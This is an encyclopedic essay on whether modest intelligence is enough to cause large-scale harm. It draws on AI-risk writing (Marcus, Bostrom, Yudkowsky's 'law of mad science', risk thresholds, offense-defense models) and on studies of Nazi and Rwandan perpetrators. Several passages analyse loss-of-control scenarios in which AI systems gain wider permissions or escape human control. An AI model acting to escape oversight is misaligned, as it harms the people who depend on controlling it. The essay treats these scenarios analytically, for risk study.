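# Whether modest intelligence suffices to cause large-scale harm

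## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether modest intelligence suffices to cause large-scale harm. Some hold that causing mass death or disruption takes exceptional ability, whether the actor is a person or a machine. Others hold that ordinary or even poor ability is enough once the actor has access, tools, numbers or an institution to work through. The dispute matters in practice because AI companies and some governments decide how much caution an AI system needs largely by how capable they think it is.

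In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that ordinary ability is enough to cause large-scale harm. Much of the literature tied the danger from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as able as people at nearly everything, or to superintelligence, a machine far more able than people. Marcus did not expect language models to lead to either. In the near term he worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable but very widely used software that companies were connecting to other software and to people. He wrote that ordinary humans have caused all kinds of problems throughout history, and that in principle "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". In many ways, he argued, the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access.

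Part of his argument is that language models posed little problem while only researchers knew of them, and became more dangerous when criminals took an interest and developers connected them to the outside world. Neither change, he argues, made the models more intelligent. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a technology news site, says more bluntly that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough to cause harm.

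People who disagree that modest intelligence suffices tend to start from the gap between machine and human ability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds this one in four speakers: AI passes human intelligence, a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and so people cannot control AI. If this reasoning is right, a system of modest intelligence lacks the advantage that would make it uncontrollable.

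### Intelligence, knowledge, capability and access

The answer depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition nearly settles the question before any evidence is considered, because a person who sets out to kill thousands and succeeds has achieved a difficult goal and so looks intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), objects that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

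One reader replied to Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader wrote that though extreme power may not go to the cleverest people, intelligence may still be a strong input to it. That seems right, and the same point will matter for thresholds, because even if an actor can manage without much of something, more of it may still make a difference.

Other writers also distinguish ability from its results. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats intelligence as making the fullest use of limited knowledge and resources, which does not guarantee success. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who split intelligence into capability and power because they find the word too slippery to reason with. A narrow sense works best here. *Modest intelligence* is problem-solving ability no greater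 than that of an ordinary competent person at the task in question, or, in a machine, less. This standard is generous, since an average airline pilot counts as modest at flying despite years of training that most people lack.

A burst pipe in a block of flats shows how someone can have intelligence, knowledge, capability or access without having all four. A clever guest has intelligence, and could work out the plumbing given an hour and a plan of the building. A retired plumber has knowledge, because he fitted the stopcock in the basement and remembers where it is, but he can no longer turn it because of his bad wrists. His daughter, also a plumber, has the capability, and would shut off the water almost every time she tried. None of them has a key to the basement, but the caretaker does. He is no quicker than anyone else and knows little about pipes, but he can stop the flood by turning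 a handle marked with an arrow, and he could start one the same way.

*Capability* is what a person or system can do at a given task when it tries, as measured by tests. A plumber who isn't working still has the capability to fix a pipe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system, too, has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

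*Access* is the authority, connections, materials or position an actor can use to affect the world, like the caretaker's key. For AI systems, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, an email account is an affordance, and authorisation to send messages without a human's approval is a permission.

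The caretaker's job is easy because an engineer designed the valve and somebody labelled it. The valve contains *built-in skill*, which is skill that someone or something else has already put into a tool, organism or institution. If the handle sticks, though, he needs a feel for how hard he can lean on it before the stem snaps. That is *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. Built-in skill lowers the ability an actor needs, and a need for tacit knowledge raises it, sometimes at a step that looks trivial in the instructions.

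### Three claims that people run together

Three claims are easily confused in arguments about AI, though each needs its own evidence: that an ordinary person can do great harm, that a simple machine can, and that a capable machine can when an unskilled person uses it.

For the ordinary person, the relevant evidence is the measured ability and schooling of people who took part in mass killing, and the histories of people who tried to cause mass harm, including those who failed. If a hundred ordinary people tried and one succeeded, it would be true that modest intelligence can suffice, but the ninety-nine failures would be more informative about the risk. The support each person had also matters. A clerk in a murderous state and a man acting alone may score the same on a test, but their cases support very different conclusions.

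Pathogens, self-copying programs and faulty software have little or no mind, so the damage they do bears on the claim about simple machines. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people can lose control of machines well before those machines outdo them at everything, because limited systems become hard to control at sufficient scale or when they feed into consequential decisions. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because a program that operates simply may still be the work of very good engineers, in which case its damage reflects their ability. ITWeb raises the same difficulty about today's AI, whose performance depends on data centres, software integrations and people who correct errors, so it is unclear whether the intelligence is in the model or in the whole arrangement.

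*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) states the remaining claim, that the right machine in the wrong hands is a disaster. A controlled trial would test this by having some novices attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with the resources they already had, such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the *uplift*. Good exam answers from an AI system are weaker evidence, because a novice may lack tacit knowledge that no answer supplies.

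This last claim fits oddly under "modest intelligence suffices", because the machine contributes the ability and the human contributes intent and perhaps access. If trials support the claim, regulators have a reason to measure what machines can do. Evidence of harm from simple machines weakens that reason, since a capability test might pass them as harmless. Evidence about ordinary people does not settle whether such tests are useful. It may mean that AI adds little to an existing danger, or that something other than a lack of intelligence stops most would-be attackers.

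### Suffices given what else?

Nothing is sufficient by itself; a match is enough to burn down a barn only if there is dry hay and air and nobody puts the fire out. A complete sufficiency claim therefore has to include the actor's ability, the other conditions in place and the size of the harm. In Marcus's example, the other conditions include a stock of working warheads, the means to deliver them and a chain of command that obeys. Thousands of skilled people supplied all that before the fool arrived. Because the example takes access as given, it separates intelligence from access clearly but proves little about actors who have to obtain access first.

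If all the difficulty lies in meeting the other conditions, the claim that modest intelligence suffices is true but not very informative. It is then more useful to ask how many actors meet those conditions and whether that number is growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has remarked that the IQ needed to destroy the world keeps falling, which could be read to mean that the number is growing.

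The question also leaves the size of the harm open. *Large-scale harm* here means hundreds of deaths or more, or comparably severe disruption. This range is so wide that a claim about it is hard to assess without an order of magnitude, and we should distinguish four.

| Order of magnitude | A familiar comparison | What usually has to be in place besides the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths | The loss of one large airliner | A position or tool that puts many lives within one person's reach |
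| Thousands | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | A team with money and planning, or a failure in something many people depend on |
| Millions | The worst epidemics, famines and wars | Something that spreads by itself, an arsenal, or a state |
| The survival of civilisation | No precedent | All of that, and the failure of every attempt to contain the harm or recover from it |

The harm in each row does not necessarily take more intelligence to cause than the harm in the row above. Harm that spreads by itself can grow from hundreds of deaths to millions with no further skill from whoever started it. But larger harms often take more of everything besides intelligence, and defenders have more chances to interrupt a larger undertaking.

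The last row needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live dispersed across the planet in differing circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. Someone who predicts extinction or irreversible collapse has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step in the chain is not evidence for the rest. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction for loss of control over AI, separating harms that people could contain at great cost from maximally severe and permanent ones such as extinction. They also found that researchers disagree about how capable an AI would have to be for people to lose control of it. Some tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

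Marcus's position depends on which row of the table is being discussed. His example of a fool with the codes belongs in the bottom row, but his forecast about AI was more restrained. A few months after the essay, he told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that extinction did not much concern him for the time being because the scenarios were not concrete enough.

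### From sufficiency to thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers.

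A critic of such rules can argue that modest intelligence is enough to cause large-scale harm, so a system can be dangerous without being very capable, and measuring capability therefore does not measure risk.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

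risk(c, a) = P(c, a) × S(c, a)

Here c is the actor's capability, a is access and all the other conditions, P is the probability of harm over some period, and S is the size of that harm. The claim that modest intelligence suffices means that P is above zero for some low value of c and some value of a. The claim that capability does not measure risk needs a further premise, that P and S stay the same when c changes. The example of a fool with nuclear codes cannot establish this premise, because it fixes c at one low value and gives no information about P or S at other values.

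Modest intelligence can suffice for a disaster even if greater intelligence makes the disaster much more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak AI system in a certain job has one chance in 10,000 per year of causing a thousand deaths, and a strong system in the same job has one chance in 100. The weak system suffices in the sense that it can cause the disaster. But the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year with the weak system and 10 with the strong one, so a test that told them apart would detect a hundredfold difference in risk and be useful even though either system could cause the disaster.

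Koessler and colleagues give a reason to doubt the further premise: many capabilities serve both good and bad ends. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, and a better model would presumably help both more. Capability can also change risk by affecting access. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would not need people to let it into weapons facilities, since it could hack its way in. That machine is hypothetical, but Stix and colleagues describe a more ordinary route, in which economic and strategic pressure pushes organisations to use systems in higher-stakes settings and with wider permissions as the systems improve. In both cases c and a rise together, which makes Marcus's contrast between intelligence and access harder to maintain.

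Greater capability can also reduce risk. Marcus feared mediocre AI partly because it was unreliable, and a more capable system in the same job might make fewer mistakes. Capability would then lower the risk of accidents while raising the risk of misuse, so one overall capability score would be a confusing guide to total risk. This looks like a better argument for the critic than the original inference, because it does not require capability to be irrelevant.

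Some of the disagreement is also over what counts as capability and what counts as access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, holds that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which seems to directly contradict Marcus. But its examples of capabilities include executing code and altering an agent's permissions, and whether a deployed agent can do those things depends partly on what its operators have connected it to.

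If modest intelligence can be enough to cause large-scale harm, that does support the weaker conclusion that falling below every threshold does not make a system safe. There can be *missed cases*, meaning serious harm involving a system that a threshold had not marked as dangerous. How much these cases count against thresholds depends on how frequent and how large they are compared with the harms from systems above the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues grant that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and on a society's preparedness. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are still too unreliable to base decisions on. To overturn that recommendation, a critic would have to show that capability is a very poor proxy or that regulators could measure something better.

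## Theoretical arguments about how much skill destruction requires

If an actor's skill barely affects the chance of a disaster, capability is a poor proxy for risk. Several writers have tried to work out from general principles how much skill it takes to cause a disaster. They reach different answers partly because they hold different things fixed, such as the attacker's tools, the number of attackers or the strength of the defence.

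### Destroying and building

The simplest argument is that destroying is easier than building. Piano makers need long training and many months of work to make a concert piano, but anyone with a hammer can ruin it in minutes. The piano plays only if thousands of parts are in the right place, and nearly every other arrangement of them leaves it broken. In *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013), the security technologist Bruce Schneier applies the same argument to attackers in general, writing that "entropy is on their side" because destroying something is easier than preventing, defending against or recovering from that destruction.

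This argument only compares destroying something with building or protecting it, so it doesn't establish how much skill destroying takes. One task can be easier than another and still be beyond most people. The argument also weakens as the target grows. Someone who wanted to ruin every piano in a country would need no extra skill with a hammer, but would need addresses, transport, a way past thousands of locked doors and enough time before anyone noticed the pattern. Schneier accepts something similar about whole societies, writing that for the most part society still wins because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

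A plan for a very large attack has many parts that have to work together. Most combinations of people, money and equipment would therefore presumably fail to carry one out, just as most arrangements of a piano's parts would not make a working piano.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a large attack stopped being difficult. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

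Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that glass, metal and a battery were enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government closed the physics departments, students would try to guess the reason. Confiscating the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Before long any inventive science student could make a bomb, and Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his more pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

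The thought experiment shows that the skill needed for mass destruction depends on facts about nature and on what people have already invented. No general principle guarantees that the skill requirement will stay high. But the experiment can't show that any real technology resembles easy nukes, and Bostrom doesn't claim that one does.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

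- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of global GDP for more than a decade. Even the minimum is far worse than most large-scale harm, though well short of extinction.

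Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability that depend on skill to very different degrees. Easy nukes illustrates Type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In Type 2a, powerful actors such as nuclear states can already cause devastation and have incentives to do so, for example because whoever strikes first would survive. In Type 2b, many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up, as it would if global warming were several times worse than it is. In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a catastrophe by using it in good faith.

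Type 2b needs the least ability, since anyone can drive a car or cut down a few trees, and it needs no ill will. But no one person causes the harm alone. In Type 0, even very able people can cause harm by accident. The scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had made a wrong assumption about the bomb's fuel.

For Type 1, Bostrom describes a trade-off between how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. If any halfwit could make a powerful bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky bomb, most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could spend that year making a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably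 fall within a few years, since only one group would have to succeed. He points out that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda did seek nuclear and biological weapons. A team of modest ability could therefore be enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains such a technology, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is moving towards easy nukes, and worries about relying too much on governance to prevent them. Whether there is such a trend is a different question from whether a black ball exists, because a black ball could turn up tomorrow without any trend leading to it, and destruction could become gradually easier for centuries without ever becoming easy.

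### A falling IQ cutoff

Under Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* takes it as a tongue-in-cheek reference to Gordon Moore, who in 1965 predicted how fast the number of transistors on a chip would grow. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a forum post, treats the law as worth heeding but vague. It observes that the law is stronger than Bostrom's hypothesis, because Bostrom asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were cheap and small, while the law implies that they are getting cheaper and smaller.

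Joke or not, the law is definite enough to calculate with. Testers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about 16% of people above 115, 2.3% above 130 and 0.13% above 145. Suppose that the world has 8.2 billion people, that one in a million wants to destroy it, and that this wish has nothing to do with ability. Then 8,200 people have the intent, and

able and willing = 8,200 × share of people above the cutoff

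| IQ cutoff | People able and willing | Years for the cutoff to fall this far from 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 11 | 0 |
| 130 | 187 | 22.5 |
| 115 | 1,300 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,100 | 67.5 |

The number rises quickly at first, although nobody in the model becomes cleverer or more malicious. Lowering the required score from 145 to 130 multiplies it by 17, because far more people score between 130 and 145 than above 145. The next fifteen-point drop multiplies it by 7, and the one after that by about 3. The number can never pass 8,200, so eventually a shortage of willing people limits the danger more than a shortage of able ones.

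In a related argument, Schneier says that as a group grows and it gets easier for one member to destroy it, the odds that somebody does so approach certainty. If each of *n* able and willing people had a 1% chance per year of succeeding, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 11 people, 85% for 187 and almost 100% for 1,300. With 187 such people, the world would be very unlikely to last a decade. Its survival is some evidence that the cutoff is above 130 or that the other inputs are too pessimistic, although people could only make this observation in a world that had survived.

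The assumption that intent is independent of ability may well be false. Suppose that people with IQs above 130 are ten times less likely than others to want to destroy the world, perhaps because their lives tend to go better. There would then be 1 able and willing person at a cutoff of 145, 19 at 130 and about 1,130 at 115. Lowering the cutoff from 130 to 115 would therefore multiply the number by 60 instead of 7. The world would be safer than the simple model implies while the cutoff stayed above 130, but the danger would rise much more suddenly once it fell below that.

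Intent may also change over time. Bostrom suggests that after one easy nuclear attack, everyone would know such attacks were possible, which makes it more plausible that others would choose to carry one out. His argument holds as long as enough of the people with apocalyptic motives also have the means, even if motive and means are not independent.

A single scale of ability is harder to defend. A large attack might take technical skill, the ability to manage people and the ability to keep a secret, and someone can be excellent at one of these and bad at another. If the task needed three unrelated talents, each at the level of the top 2.3%, the expected number of willing people with all three would be about 0.1 instead of 187. A team could pool its members' talents, if they could find and trust one another. An attacker could also buy expertise or use tools that do much of the skilled work.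 The model also leaves out access to materials, so the 187 people may include many who could never get them.

The steady trend has the least support. The forum post expresses doubt that the size and timing of the steps have stayed the same throughout the history of science, from the medieval scholar Alhazen to Claude Shannon, the twentieth-century founder of information theory, and tentatively attributes the pace mostly to economic growth. Nobody has measured the minimum IQ at any date, so there are no data to test the trend.

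Recent work on terrorism only weakly supports the idea that the skill needed for destruction is steadily falling. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that generative AI can improve the efficiency, accessibility and scale of some terrorist activities, but finds limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce an existing trend towards lone-actor attacks and also strengthen state counterterrorism. Both concern harms much smaller than the end of the world, and might not reveal a slow fall in the skill needed for the largest harms.

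Society can also raise the cutoff. Schneier notes that surveillance and restrictions on dangerous technology work better against amateurs than against professionals, so they are most useful against the people who, according to the law, will become dangerous. He doesn't expect this to last, since "today's Ph.D. theses are tomorrow's high-school science-fair projects".

In a later essay, *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, Schneier contrasts his view with the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined. He argues that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while his own describes the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. That distinction seems right, so falling rates of violence can't refute the law. But Schneier says only that his trend seems to be exponential, and he gives no figures.

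Under the model, a modest fall in the required skill might greatly increase the number of potential attackers, but the model is not evidence that the required skill is falling. The dates in the table are no better supported than the eighteen months in the joke.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

In Yudkowsky's law, a person below the cutoff can't destroy the world and a person above it can. Real undertakings are usually less clear-cut, because they consist of many steps and a failure at any one of them can ruin the whole. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability

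p^n

Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a twenty-step task only 12% of the time. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time, and so is nearly seven times as likely to finish. Whether that nine-point gap in skill is small depends on how one measures it, because the second person also makes only a tenth as many mistakes. But even an improvement from 90% to 91% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 15%.

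On this model, the number of steps left to the actor matters as much as the actor's skill. Ruining a piano takes one step, as does the task facing Marcus's fool with the nuclear codes. Assembling a large attack from nothing takes many more, so modest ability is a much greater handicap.

A long task can also cancel out the increase in attackers that comes with a lower ability cutoff. Suppose each of the 1,300 willing people above an IQ of 115 makes one attempt at a twenty-step task. If the top 11 manage 99% per step, they can expect 9 successes between them. If the remaining 1,290 or so manage 90% per step, they can expect about 157, which makes them by far the greater danger. If this larger group manages only 70% per step, it can expect just one. These success rates are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them. How much danger a lower cutoff would add therefore depends on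 how quickly reliability falls with ability at the particular task.

An unskilled actor can also try again. Ten independent attempts at the 12% task will produce at least one success 73% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^10 ≈ 0.73

About thirteen attempts would match the more skilled person's single attempt, but only if nobody detects the failures. If each failure carried a 50% chance that the police would stop the actor for good, the actor would have only a 22% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and allowing more attempts would hardly raise it. If every failure led to arrest, the chance would stay at 12%, the same as for a single attempt. Failures also use up money, materials and accomplices, even when the police never hear of them.

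The attempts also have to be independent. Someone who fails because he lacks a piece of tacit knowledge will probably fail the same way next time. In the extreme case, 12% of people can always do the task and the rest never can. Ten attempts by one person would then be no more likely to succeed than one, but if ten different people each tried once, at least one would still succeed 73% of the time. Arguments from the number of AI copies have the same problem, since identical copies might all lack the same knowledge.

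Repeating a single step can help far more than repeating the whole task. If someone who gets each step right 90% of the time notices every mistake and can retry that step once, the failure rate per step falls from 10% to 1%. The chance of finishing all twenty steps then rises from 12% to 82%. A cook can correct a soup by tasting it and adding salt, but this doesn't work for tasks where mistakes show only at the end. Feedback can make up for a lack of skill only where mistakes are visible, easy to correct and unlikely to attract attention.

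The model gives one reason why small differences in skill could matter so much, but it can't show how many steps a real attack has or how often people fail at them.

### When attack and defence both grow

In the arguments so far, the defender only catches people. Military scholars usually study attackers and defenders together. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their article responds to critics who say the balance has no agreed definition and nobody can measure it.

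Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense also depends on how much both sides invest. Doubling both armies, or both sides' spending on computer security, can change who has the advantage even though the ratio stays the same. In their simple models, increasing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

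One of these models concerns undiscovered flaws in software. A system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. An attacker can use only a flaw that the defender has missed, so as long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (1 − D/N)

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. The attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them.

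The same thing happens in their model of a ground invasion. An attacker can concentrate troops wherever the defensive line is thin, until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. A wall along an entire border is therefore much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

This model implies that there is no fixed minimum of skill for an attacker. Suppose an attacker can find only one of the ten flaws. The chance that it is usable is 10% if the defender has found nine flaws, and 50% if the defender has found five. Any IQ cutoff would therefore depend partly on the defence, and could rise or fall as the defence changed.

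Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a point by the defender makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but not if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and interceptors would get in one another's way if a defender tried to fill the sky with them. Suppose interceptors stop 90% of incoming missiles and the rest all hit. If the attacker launches ten missiles and the defender launches ten interceptors, the target takes one hit. If each side launches a hundred, the target takes ten, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

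The paper leaves pathogen attacks and various forms of terrorism to future work, which limits its use for the question of modest intelligence, because people worry about these cases most. A defender probably could never fully cover every crowded place, so terrorism may never reach the stage at which growth favours defence. But an attack on one crowded place usually does limited damage. A pathogen could be worse in both respects if it were hard to keep out and could spread from a single gap.

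The software model assumes that developers introduce no new flaws during the search. If they introduce flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender never catches up. The model also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. If both sides used similar automated tools, they might find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. On AI and computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found nine arguments in the literature for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which builds on Garfinkel and Dafoe, classifies the factors that affect the balance between offence and defence.

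Defenders may also be slower to adopt new tools. Schneier argues that attackers generally benefit from new technology first, because bureaucracy and law don't hold them back. In the model with ten flaws, if an attacker goes from finding one flaw to finding five while the defender still finds only one, the attacker can expect 4.5 usable flaws. Once the defender also finds five, that number falls to 2.5. An attacker of modest ability could do a lot of damage before the defender catches up, even if better tools eventually favoured the defence.

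## Intelligence tests and schooling of people who took part in mass killing

Theory can't settle how able someone has to be to take part in mass killing, so this section looks at how able participants have been. Direct measurements are rare. The best known come from the prison at Nuremberg, where the Allies held the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany for trial in 1945 and 1946. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the prison, gave 21 defendants the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard adult intelligence test of the time, and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). They ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged about 128, which only about 3% of people exceed.

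There are several reasons to doubt that these scores show large-scale killing requires very clever people. Gilbert used a German adaptation of an American test. David Wechsler had set the scale by testing Americans, mostly New Yorkers, so nobody knows what an average German would have scored on Gilbert's version. The scale also compares people with others of their own age, so a man of 68 could get a high score with a performance that would earn a man of 30 a much lower one. Prison could have raised or lowered the scores. The defendants were afraid of execution, which probably made it harder to concentrate, but they were also bored and vain, and some competed to do well.

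The biggest problem with these scores is how the defendants were selected. Prosecutors picked prominent survivors of a government, including ministers, generals and a former head of the central bank. People who reach the top of a large state probably tend to score above average whatever the state does, so the scores may reflect the intelligence needed to rise in government rather than to kill. The highest scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht, was one of three defendants the tribunal acquitted. The lowest scorer was Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, whom the tribunal sentenced to death. His score of 106 is ordinary, and the lowest score matters more than the average in judging how much intelligence suffices.

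Academic degrees were common among the commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS and police units that shot well over a million people, most of them Jews, behind the German front in the east. Otto Rasch, who led one of the four units, had two doctorates. In Einsatzgruppe A, nine of the seventeen leaders held a doctorate. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 senior officials of the Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters that ran these units, and found that about two-thirds had been to university. These degrees are good evidence that education doesn't stop people from committing mass murder. But the office recruited young graduates, especially lawyers, much as a ministry would, so the degrees give little reason to think the murders required education.

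### The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning studied men of much lower rank. His *Ordinary Men* (1992) uses the post-war interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg. Their average age was 39. About 63% were working class, including dockers, lorry drivers and waiters, and most of the others had lower-middle-class jobs, such as clerk. Hardly any had stayed at school past 14 or 15, which was normal for Germans of their generation.

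By Browning's count, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka, about 166 deaths for each man. Before the first massacre, in the village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting had started, but Browning estimates that at most about a fifth of the men refused or evaded the killing. They dropped out mostly because they found it unbearable, and lack of ability had little to do with it.

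Browning attributes the behaviour of the rest mainly to conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), attributes it to a German hatred of Jews. Intelligence plays little part in either explanation.

However, other parts of the German state had already identified the policemen's victims, disarmed them, confined many of them to ghettos and arranged the trains. The battalion is strong evidence that ordinary men can kill tens of thousands of people once an institution has done this work, but it is little evidence of what the same 500 men could have done by themselves.

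### Rwanda

Researchers have studied the killers more systematically in Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, members of the Hutu majority there killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The government that followed believed that poor schooling had made people easy to manipulate, and it strongly emphasized education. If this belief was right, the killers should have had less schooling than their neighbours.

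For *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons. Where numbers allowed, he chose them at random from prisoners who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, since they had less reason to lie than people awaiting trial. He expected the sample to underrepresent the worst killers, because many had died or were still in Congo, the main organisers were awaiting trial in Tanzania, and the most committed killers in Rwanda's prisons tended not to confess. The sample also included no soldiers who had been on active duty during the genocide. Straus's later essay *Studying Perpetrators* (2018) discusses the limits of research on perpetrators, including those at the middle and lower levels.

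His estimate of the total rests on the size of the groups that attacked. Prisoners' accounts implied an average of 22 attackers from each *cellule*, the smallest administrative unit, and he judged that genocide had occurred in 5,852 of these units:

22 × 5,852 = 128,744

He then added about 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and raised the number per unit to 30–35 because group membership changed over the weeks. He also made a small reduction for areas with few Tutsi or little time before rebels arrived. This gave 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. He described the adjustment for changing membership as a best guess.

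A Rwandan government study attributes 37.9% of deaths in the genocide to machetes, 16.8% to clubs and 14.8% to firearms, though Straus warns that nobody can verify its accuracy. *Machetes and Firearms* (Verwimp, 2006) reports that 83% of rural households already owned a machete in 1984. If the government's figures are roughly right, more than half of the victims were killed with machetes or clubs, which took no technical skill to use and which most farmers had at home.

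Later researchers had far more records. After the genocide, Rwanda set up community courts, called *gacaca*, to try suspects. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2022) use records from about 1.6 million of these trials to estimate that between 847,000 and 888,000 people took part in some way. They acknowledge that the court data are flawed and miss some participants. Most participants committed only property crimes, usually looting. According to a summary from the researchers' university, *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda*, courts found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of a violent offence, which is not far above Straus's estimate despite the very different method. The median age of participants was 34, older than theories of violent crime would predict.

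### Schooling of killers and of their neighbours

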